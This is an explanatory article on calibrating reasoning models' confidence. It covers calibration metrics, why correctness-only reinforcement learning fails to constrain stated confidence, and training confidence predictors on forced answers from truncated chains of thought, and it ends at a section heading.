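# Calibrating confidence in reasoning models using truncated chains of thought

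## Why reasoning models misjudge their own accuracy

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the first. The model may try one approach, check it, drop it and start another. This extra text raises accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. People who use the answer also need to know how likely it is to be right, so they can decide whether to act on it, check it or have the model think longer. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct.

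Much of a reasoning model's training is reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks each final answer against the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. This is called outcome-only reinforcement learning when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

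Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can ask the model to state it, as in "90%" or "almost certain" (stated confidence). They can ask the same question many times and count how many of the sampled answers agree. They can also train a probe, a small network that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) as input and outputs a probability. These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so studies that use different methods may not be measuring the same thing.

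### Three measures of calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, then averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Here, ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. The model is underconfident in the top row and overconfident in the other two, but all three gaps add to the error. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.60) from mean confidence (0.70) gives an overconfidence of 0.10, a cruder measure because gaps in opposite directions cancel. ECE is therefore always at least as large as the overconfidence.

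The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each. At 0.7, the two correct answers contribute 0.09 each and the two wrong ones 0.49 each. The two wrong answers at 0.3 contribute 0.09 each. The sum over all ten answers is 1.38, so the Brier score is 0.138.

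AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The four correct answers at 0.9 rank above all four wrong ones, which gives 16 points. The two correct answers at 0.7 rank above the two wrong ones at 0.3 and tie with the two at 0.7, which gives 3 points each. The total is 22 out of 24, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

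Another model could get the same six answers right but report 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and its Brier score is 0.24, worse than 0.138. Its confidence can't be used to tell the four wrong answers from the six correct ones. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

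In real models, ECE can also worsen while AUROC improves. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and asked it for its confidence again. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.109 while AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. Almost all of the model's confidence scores were now either 95% or 65%. It was overconfident, but its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong.

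### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Suppose an answer is correct with probability $p$, the model states confidence $c$, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $p$, which doesn't depend on $c$, so training rewards no stated confidence more than any other. This remains true under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a training signal of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, whether the model stated 55% confidence or 99%.

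Compare the Brier score, whose expected value is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$. This is smallest exactly at $c = p$, so a model that minimised it would have to report its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with that property a proper scoring rule. Training objectives in reinforcement learning are not proper scoring rules, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, point out when they explain why models come out of training on human feedback with poor token probabilities. (Some newer methods add a calibration term to the reward.)

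Training that rewards only correct answers encourages a model to guess. "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of success. The same reward also pushes the model to give the same answer every time it is sampled. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If a model gave A in 60% of its samples and B in the rest, its agreement would be perfectly calibrated, because each answer's share of the samples would match its chance of being right. That model would be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gave A would be right 60% of the time, so training pushes towards it, even though its samples agree completely on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

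This argument implies only that the reward does not constrain stated confidence or a probe's confidence, not that either must get worse. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and measured confidence with a probe before and after. Across their mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 62.1% and ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130. They read this as support for the argument above, but the detailed results are mixed. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, overconfidence did grow, with ECE rising from 0.155 to 0.195. On the easier MATH-500, all of the error was underconfidence before and after training. When they counted only bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the overall figure barely changed (0.066 to 0.065). On tests of coding, logic and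 science, ECE fell.

Reasoning models also answer "I don't know" far less often, though reinforcement learning may not be the direct cause. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same size and origin at different stages of training. On two sets of factual questions, the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unattempted. A version fine-tuned on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 left 76, and one with reinforcement learning on top of that left 63. Nearly all of the drop came with the fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Accuracy improved too little to justify attempting so many more questions. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, it went from 5.3% to 7.3% and then to 6.8%.

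### Why calibration from pretraining can be lost

Language models start out better calibrated than this. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The loss it minimises, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, which gives some reason to expect well-calibrated probabilities for single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tried to explain when this calibration extends to whole answers, however the model phrases them.

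Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence by how much its answers agree. They sample 50 responses to a question, group those that mean the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and take the share of the largest group. Suppose that, on questions where this share is 70%, the leading answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from every wording of the leading answer whenever the share is 70% would then lower the training loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no change of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

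How easily a model can learn this change depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the change it must adjust its first token according to how likely it is to end at the leading answer. For "What is the capital of France?" the network can compute that likelihood from the question alone. For a problem that needs a page of algebra, it usually can't, which is why it writes out the algebra. The change is then hard to learn, so the argument gives no reason to expect the model to be calibrated.

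Results from more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters fit the prediction well. Base models (those with pretraining only) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they used a chain of thought. In a more direct test, a small add-on was trained to predict, from a grade-school maths question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Calibration was also good where the add-on predicted this distribution well.

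The theory identifies where there is no reason to expect calibration, but it does not predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident there. Base models with a chain of thought were underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a small plurality of the samples. Models given further training were typically overconfident, although with a chain of thought they were still underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident only on competition problems. The theory also concerns agreement between samples, so it does not apply directly to a percentage that the model writes down.

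### What the measurements show

For stated confidence, then, one has to measure, and the published measurements disagree. The most favourable come from Yoon and colleagues, who tested six reasoning models against ordinary counterparts built on the same 32-billion-parameter bases. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. In 33 of 36 comparisons the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure. (The published rows for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit, probably by a copying error, so the exact count is a little doubtful.)

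On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 72.7% and 71.8%, so the better calibration did not come from being right more often. Yoon and colleagues traced it to the chain of thought. They cut chains at every tenth of their length, asked for an answer and a confidence at each cut, and found that calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models but not in the others. When they removed detours and reconsiderations, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, ECE on TriviaQA worsened from 0.042 to 0.161.

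Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini thinking model on five question-answering benchmarks, and found that stated confidence was typically above 85%, even on wrong answers. For Claude and o3-mini, they also varied the amount of thinking from low to high. They write in their abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but in their results, average calibration and accuracy both improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5% compared with low effort. Calibration worsened on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more. It also worsened on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

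That last result comes from questions selected because every answer was wrong, so accuracy is zero by construction and ECE equals the average confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on them. The rise in ECE with effort does mean that longer thinking made o3-mini surer of its persistent mistakes, but it doesn't measure calibration over all questions.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that confidence rises during reasoning because an early hypothesis shapes the text that follows. The text becomes more consistent with the hypothesis, which makes the model more confident whether or not the hypothesis is true. This is plausible, though the paper's formal version assumes that a model never abandons its first hypothesis, and chains of thought show models doing so. The experiment adds little evidence. It used 47 trick questions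 and Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-following model rather than a reasoning model, and set the thinking budget through the wording of the prompt. Only 42% of responses across the study were usable. As the budget grows, the reported ECE goes from 0.044 with no reasoning to 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015, while the reported overconfidence goes from 0.493 to 0.249, 0.336 and 0.245. ECE cannot be smaller than overconfidence on the same answers, so at least one of these series is wrong. If the overconfidence figures are correct, the model was most overconfident with no reasoning, which is the opposite of the paper's main claim.

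The more careful studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one, whereas Mei and colleagues compared a reasoning model with itself at a higher level of effort. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, still be overconfident, and gain nothing from being made to think longer. Yoon and colleagues also tested longer thinking by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain, and saw no reliable improvement.

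Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. If a model's stated confidence stays near 90% on every question, its ECE will be low on easy benchmarks and high on hard ones. Three of the four models that Mei and colleagues tested come close to this pattern, with a nearly perfect negative correlation between accuracy and ECE across benchmarks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect in a preregistered study of 11 models. In its LifeEval test, models guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The study checks these probabilities against actuarial tables. On the one-year version, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%, but they were underconfident on the easiest versions. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated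 overall than the six chat models (average ECE 0.037 against 0.150), and their overconfidence grew far less with difficulty. However, the two groups do not share base models, and the chat group includes some small and old models.

Changes in accuracy can also be mistaken for changes in confidence. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning chains cut ECE on AIME problems from 0.752 to 0.240, while accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7%. If the error was all overconfidence, as these figures suggest, mean confidence was about 85% before and 90% after, so ECE fell because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. The model also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813. On SimpleQA, where reasoning improved accuracy little, ECE went from 0.623 to 0.702 with fine-tuning and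 back to 0.624 with reinforcement learning. The SimpleQA comparison is uneven, however, because it counted only attempted questions, and the reasoning models attempted many that the ordinary model had declined.

The TriviaQA result is harder to dismiss because accuracy there stayed almost constant. The results suggest that a chain of thought often makes stated confidence more reliable on moderately difficult questions, but not on questions the model mostly gets wrong, where users most need it to be reliable.

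### The truncation procedure

One can train directly for good confidence estimates, using truncated chains of thought to produce the labels. The model first writes a chain of thought for a question with a known answer. The chain is then cut at several points, and the question plus the thinking up to a cut is called a prefix. Adding the marker that closes the model's thinking to the end of a prefix makes the model answer at once, which is called a forced answer. Several forced answers are sampled from each prefix and compared with the known answer, and the share that is correct becomes the label, so three right out of four gives 0.75. A predictor is then trained to output that share from the prefix alone. Wang and colleagues use a probe as the predictor, but a model can also learn to write the number out, and either could be trained to predict a different probability. After training, the predictor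 can estimate confidence at any point in a new chain without an answer key or further sampling.

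## Choosing which probability to estimate

At least four different probabilities could be called the chance that the model gets a question right, and the labels determine which one a predictor learns. Below, $q$ denotes the question, $h$ a prefix, $z$ a complete chain of thought and $a$ the answer that follows it.

| Probability | Definition | How to estimate it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
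| Solvability | $P(\text{final answer correct} \mid q)$ | Run the model many times from the question and count correct final answers | Whether to give the question to this model or another |
| Answerability | $P(\text{forced answer correct} \mid h)$ | Close the thinking at the end of the prefix and sample many forced answers | Whether to stop now |
| Continuation success | $P(\text{final answer correct} \mid h)$ | Let the model think on from the prefix many times and count correct final answers | Whether to keep thinking along this chain |
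| Answer confidence | $P(a \text{ correct} \mid q, z, a)$ | Check many finished answers that received the same confidence | Whether to trust this answer |

Solvability is continuation success before the model has written anything. Answerability and continuation success are equal at the end of the chain, when no thinking remains.

Answer confidence is harder to estimate by sampling. A finished answer is either right or wrong, so its label is 0 or 1, and running the model again produces other answers rather than more evidence about this one.

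### A worked example

Suppose a model has written 2,000 tokens on a counting problem. It has split the problem into the right cases but has counted only a few of them. Of 100 fresh attempts, 70 end correctly, so solvability is 0.70. Of 100 forced answers from the prefix, 25 are correct, because the model has to guess the counts for the remaining cases. Of 100 continuations from the prefix, 80 end correctly.

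A system that stops thinking once confidence passes 0.75 should use answerability, which is 0.25 here, so it would continue. If its predictor estimates continuation success instead, the estimate is 0.80, and the system stops and returns an answer with a 25% chance of being right. A system that abandons unpromising chains might make the opposite mistake, treating the 0.25 as the chance of eventual success and passing the question to a more expensive model, although the current model had an 80% chance of solving it.

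Solvability can't replace answer confidence either. Suppose one continuation counts every case and confirms the total by a second method, while another skips a case. A good predictor might give their answers confidences of 0.95 and 0.30. Assigning the solvability of 0.70 to both would hide this difference.

Solvability does help in deciding whether to continue or start again. Here, continuing is better (0.80 against 0.70) if tokens are unlimited. With a limited budget, the two options must be compared over equal amounts of further text. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this by comparing the success gained by extending unfinished attempts with the success gained by fresh attempts of the same length.

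### Confidence before and after thinking

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state two confidences in each response, one before thinking and one after answering. The first should estimate solvability and the second should estimate answer confidence, so they have different training targets. Suppose the model attempts a problem 32 times, the number used in training, and succeeds 24 times. The target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all 32 attempts, while the target for the second is 1 in each correct attempt and 0 in each wrong one.

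With $g$ for the group's success rate and $c$ for the correctness of one attempt (0 or 1), the reward is

$$R = c + R_{\text{format}} + \left[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - g)^2\right] + \left[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\right],$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains all the required parts. Training on this sum from the start failed. In the example above, stating 0.60 rather than 0.70 before thinking costs only 0.02, while a correct answer gains a full point. GRPO compares the total rewards within a group, so the larger differences dominated, and the confidences before thinking collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up that rewarded only the format and the confidence before thinking. It took 400 of the 500 training steps for their 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 for their 30-billion-parameter one.

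They trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods under the same conditions. The results below are for 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind, and CALIBER's scores use the confidence stated after answering.

| Rewards in training | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 7B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
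| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Plus confidence before thinking, group target | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Plus confidence after answering, group target | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
| Plus confidence after answering, individual target | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Plus confidence after answering, average of both targets | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
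| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

CALIBER is clearly the best calibrated method at 7B, but several methods are about equally good at 30B. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, CALIBER lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points at 7B and 1.6 at 30B. For every method, Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which training checkpoint to report, so all the figures are probably a little too favorable.

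CALIBER's advantage mostly carried over to other subjects. At 7B, its ECE was lower than the best alternative's on GPQA (0.093 against 0.127), TriviaQA (0.082 against 0.121) and SimpleQA (0.296 against 0.464). At 30B, its ECE was lower on GPQA (0.025 against 0.090), slightly lower on TriviaQA, and higher on SimpleQA (0.399 against 0.374), where every method answered only about 5% of questions correctly.

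Finlay and colleagues argue that group targets suit only the confidence before thinking, and individual outcomes only the confidence after the answer. In theory, using the wrong target is worse after the answer. Individual outcomes for the same question average out to its solvability, so they are noisy but unbiased targets for the confidence before thinking. A group target after the answer trains the model to estimate the wrong quantity, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same label. Even so, the model trained with group targets after the answer reached an AUROC of 0.793 at 7B, close to CALIBER's 0.806. AUROC pools all the questions, so a model can score well by separating easy questions from hard ones without detecting which of its answers to a given question are wrong.

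Swapping the two targets hardly changed ECE in mathematics at 7B (0.024 swapped, 0.028 matched) but made it much worse at 30B (0.087 swapped, 0.022 matched). Outside mathematics, the matched targets gave a lower ECE in all six comparisons. The swapped run reportedly used a 400-step warm-up, which matches CALIBER's schedule at 7B but not at 30B, so part of the 30B gap may come from the difference in schedule.

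The evidence is weaker for confidence estimated before thinking, which a system would use to decide where to send a question. Finlay and colleagues report no calibration error for it, only averages for correct and incorrect responses. For the 7B model, these averages imply a mean confidence of about 0.75 on the mathematics problems, close to its accuracy of 78%. For the 30B model, they imply a mean of about 0.93 on the mathematics problems, where its accuracy was 82%, and about 0.88 on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 5%. A system that relied on the 30B model's first estimate would almost never refer a question elsewhere. Thinking improved that model's estimates. On the mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for correct responses and from 0.91 to 0.65 for incorrect ones.

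### Labels from full continuations

CALIBER gives no estimate while the model is thinking. Most earlier work on scoring unfinished reasoning estimated continuation success to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers first paid people to label the steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced these human labels with ones computed by sampling. A language model finished the solution eight times from each step. The step's soft label was the share of these continuations that reached the known answer, and its hard label was 1 if any of them did.

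Compared with human labels for 160 steps, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but became less accurate with more, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The hard labels got worse because they count a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If each continuation has a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* trained on hard labels for convenience and found little difference when using the scores to rank solutions. For calibration, the soft label is the right one because it estimates the chance that a single continuation succeeds.

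Continuation success also differs from the correctness of a step, because a model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies a predictor trained on continuation labels as a value model, which forecasts success, rather than a checker of steps.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether process reward models are calibrated as forecasts. They took 500 questions from the MATH training set, sampled eight solutions to each, and sampled eight continuations from every step of every solution, which makes 640 continuations for a question whose solutions have ten steps. They compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, with the measured success rates of six language models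 on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024 and 2025.

The scores were too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ECE was 0.110 on MATH-500 and 0.508 on AIME. One reason is that the process reward model receives the question and the steps but no information about which model will finish the solution. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on the measured success rates, which reduced ECE to 0.086 on MATH-500 and 0.069 on AIME. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling, which pass every score through the same curve, worked less well because the error varied in size from question to question. The AIME improvement needs some caution because the Qwen model solved only 14% of those problems, so lowering nearly every score would remove much of the error without making the scores better at telling good prefixes from bad ones.

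Their fine-tuned model predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate rather than a single value. The low quantile gives a cautious estimate for deciding how many continuations to sample. If each succeeds independently with probability $p$, then reaching at least one success with probability $C$ takes

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

continuations. For $C = 0.99$ and the worked example's continuation success of 0.80, three are enough. Putting in the answerability of 0.25 by mistake would give 17. Overestimates do the opposite damage. The original scores were so high that the rule sampled about one solution per problem on MATH-500, and the distilled Qwen model got 75.7% right. With the calibrated scores it got 85.7% right, close to the 86.4% it achieved with 64 solutions for every problem, while using 31% as many samples.

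Continuation success also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the token limit. In tests by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, what appears to be the same distilled Qwen model solved about 35% of the AIME problems, compared with 14% here. A predictor calibrated under one set-up may therefore be poorly calibrated under another.

Continuation success can be high even if the thinking so far has achieved nothing. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations from every step of many solutions. For the small Qwen3-1.7B model, continuation success stayed above 0.5 from the first step to the last in 61% of responses with thinking turned on and 24% with it off. (They left out the longest thinking responses to save computation, which probably removed many hard problems.) When success is likely from the start, an estimate of solvability would be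 nearly as good as an estimate of continuation success. A single step can still matter a great deal, as in one geometry problem where the probability of reaching the correct final answer rose from about 52% to 94% when the model found a sign error.

### Forced answers compared with continuations

Early in a chain, forced answers are correct much less often than continuations from the same prefix. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's chains on MATH-500 after 10% of their length. Forced answers were correct for 34% of problems, while at least six of eight continuations ended correctly for 70–75% of problems. By 70% of the chain, the gap was below five percentage points.

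Wang and Zhu's data don't establish their conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it. The model can write the other 90% of the chain during a continuation, so it may work out there what it had not yet computed. In one of their examples, the forced answer was 4, the result of the first step of a nested calculation whose answer was 256. The model also solved 82% of the problems from scratch, so high continuation success after 10% of the chain is unsurprising.

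Deciding whether stopping would improve accuracy requires both probabilities, because the expected gain in accuracy from stopping is answerability minus continuation success, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. If continuation success is 0.50, stopping helps when answerability is 0.75 and hurts when it is 0.25. Tracking continuation success over time doesn't remove the need to estimate answerability. An accurate forecast of continuation success already accounts for the expected effect of further thinking, so its expected next value equals its present value whether thinking improves the current answer or spoils it. If token use is penalised, the expected penalty for continuing counts in favour of stopping. In the worked example, that penalty would have to be equivalent to more than 55 percentage points of accuracy to make stopping worthwhile.

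Zhou and colleagues measured the gap at 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's forced answer was correct, sampling four continuations from each. Further thinking reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. They needed the answer key to find these points, so a deployed system could not pick them out this way. At 90 of them, they also inserted a sentence into the chain saying there had been an earlier mistake and giving a wrong answer. As in the worked example, forced answers were then much less accurate than continuations. Forced answers were correct only 32.2% of the time, while continuations still ended correctly 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

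Papers sometimes conflate the two probabilities. Wang, Zuo and colleagues describe their probe as estimating how likely a prefix is to yield the correct final answer, but they train it on forced answers, so it learns answerability. Answerability is suitable for deciding when to stop, but it would undervalue a half-finished chain that is going well. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) avoids this confusion by training its predictor on separate questions about the two outcomes.

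Forced answers take far fewer tokens to sample, which helps explain their use as labels. Zhou and colleagues allowed at most 48 tokens for a forced answer, whereas a continuation may run for thousands. However, whether a model can answer correctly from an unfinished chain depends on how it has to answer. *VERS* (2026) extracted answers from a model's unfinished chain on each of 387 questions until four in a row agreed. The agreed answer was right 39.5% of the time. Accuracy was 49.4% when the model stopped thinking at the same point and wrote out an answer, and about 53% when it kept thinking.

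## Cutting the chain and forcing an answer

Researchers must choose where to cut the chain and how to ask for the forced answer, and both choices affect the labels. After closing the thinking at a truncation point, they usually add an answer stem, an unfinished phrase such as "Final answer:" for the model to complete. The model writes a short answer, usually limited to a few dozen tokens, and a program or a second language model compares it with the known correct answer. The original chain stays unchanged, so researchers can later try other truncation points and stems on it.

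*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives an example. A model wrote 1,060 tokens on a word problem that asks for Allen's age in ten years' time, which is 109. Forced answers at seven points were:

| Tokens of thinking kept | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Each answer took four or five tokens. The first two answers give Allen's present age, so they lack only the final addition. The model always output its most likely next token, so each cut has one answer, labeled 0 for the first four cuts and 1 for the last three. Sampling several answers at each cut could give labels between 0 and 1.

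Researchers first used forced answers for purposes other than calibration. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used "early answering" to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its chain, the second half probably had little effect on the answer. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) controlled the length of thinking with "budget forcing", which either ends the thinking at a token limit and asks for an answer or suppresses the closing marker so that the model keeps thinking. The truncation procedure borrows the technique of ending the thinking early and asking for an answer.

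### The answer template

Wang, Zuo and colleagues insert a marker that closes the thinking, then add a stem, "If I were to give the final answer now, the final answer would be", followed by `\boxed{`. This LaTeX command opens a box, where models usually put their final answers to mathematics problems. The model only has to fill the box, which leaves little room for further reasoning and lets the grading program find the answer. The probe reads the hidden state at the cut, before the closing marker and the stem, so the stem affects the labels but not the probe's input, and the trained probe can run without it.

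Other stems differ mostly in wording. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) used "I have thought long enough. Now let me conclude: the final answer is". *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) instead warns the model in the original prompt that the words "Time's Up!" may interrupt it. This prepares the model for the interruption but may also change how it reasons, so the labels may not hold for chains written without the warning.

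Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, measured how much the stem's wording matters. They cut chains from two reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks every 64 tokens and used two different stems at each cut. The two stems produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Across all 46,360 pairs, however, their accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so the choice between these stems would hardly change the average label, though it could change the labels of individual prefixes.

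An early forced answer is best understood as a guess. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) points out that the stem pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have continued to deliberate. This doesn't prevent us from estimating answerability, which is defined by what happens when the model has to answer at once, but it weakens any claim that the model had already settled on that answer.

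### Where to cut

Researchers cut the chain at fixed token intervals, at paragraph breaks, before words such as "Wait", or at set percentages of its length. Each rule gives some kinds of prefix more weight than others.

| Placement | What it over-represents | Usable during generation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token interval | Long chains, and points in mid-sentence or mid-calculation | Yes |
| Paragraph break | Passages written in short paragraphs | Yes |
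| Before "Wait" and similar words | Chains with many reconsiderations, and points where an attempt has just ended | Yes |
| Percentage of the chain | Short chains, relative to the amount of text in them | No, because the finished length is unknown |

The simplest method is to cut the chain at fixed intervals. Wang and colleagues sampled eight chains for each of 80 problems and cut them every 500 tokens, which gave about 10,000 prefixes, or roughly 16 per chain. They used these prefixes to train probes for their two comparison models, the original model and the one trained with ordinary GRPO. They describe the truncation points in their main training run only as predefined token budgets. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) uses much shorter intervals, such as 64 tokens, and discards each forced answer before the model resumes reasoning.

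Cutting every 500 tokens produces four prefixes from a 2,000-token chain and 16 from an 8,000-token chain. Feng and colleagues compared 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models and found that, for most models, the shorter chains for a given question were more often correct. Fixed intervals therefore produce extra prefixes from chains that end in wrong answers. Widening the gaps between cuts as the chain grows reduces this effect.

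Cutting at paragraph breaks avoids most mid-calculation interruptions, but the number of cuts then depends on how a model lays out its text. *ETA* (2026), a method for shortening the thinking of models that use software tools, combines regular spacing with natural breaks. After every 50 tokens, it cuts at the next end of a sentence, or after another 30 tokens if no sentence ends before then.

Words such as "Wait" and "but" often mark the point where a model has finished one attempt and begins to check or replace it. A prefix that ends there is more likely to contain a candidate answer, which leaves the model less to work out when it is forced to answer. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides chains at paragraph breaks in sections that contain either word. A chain that goes straight to its answer may have no such point. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports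 in its summary of *Reasoning Theater*, a study it conducted with academic collaborators, that turning points such as "Wait" were twice as common in responses where a probe had low confidence as in those where it had high confidence, so cutting at them would over-represent uncertain chains. Individual turning points also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's estimate, so these cuts may not be especially good at catching the moment when a model finds the answer.

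Percentages give every chain the same number of cuts, which makes it easy to compare chains of different lengths. However, the same percentage can mean different amounts of thinking, since 25% is 500 tokens in a 2,000-token chain and 2,000 tokens in an 8,000-token one. Percentages also have no meaning for chains that reach the token limit before they finish. Mo and colleagues had to leave out 32 of 684 chains for this reason when they analysed answers by position. Such chains probably come disproportionately from hard problems.

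Forced answers depend only on the prefix, so none of these rules biases a particular prefix's answerability label, even if the rule used the finished length. The rules do change the mix of prefixes in the training data, which matters because a small predictor can't tell all prefixes apart. Suppose there are two kinds of prefix the predictor can't distinguish, one with an answerability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, the predictor learns to output 0.5. If it contains four of the second kind for every one of the first, the predictor learns to output 0.32, which is too low wherever the two kinds are equally common.

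The safest choice is to cut training chains at the kinds of points where the finished system will check its confidence. If the system will check every 500 tokens, cutting at that interval gives long chains more weight in training, which is appropriate because the system will check them more often too. Cutting at percentages of a chain's length is acceptable for producing training data, since those chains are already complete, but the researcher may need to reweight the prefixes to match their frequency in use.

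### Faults and how to detect them

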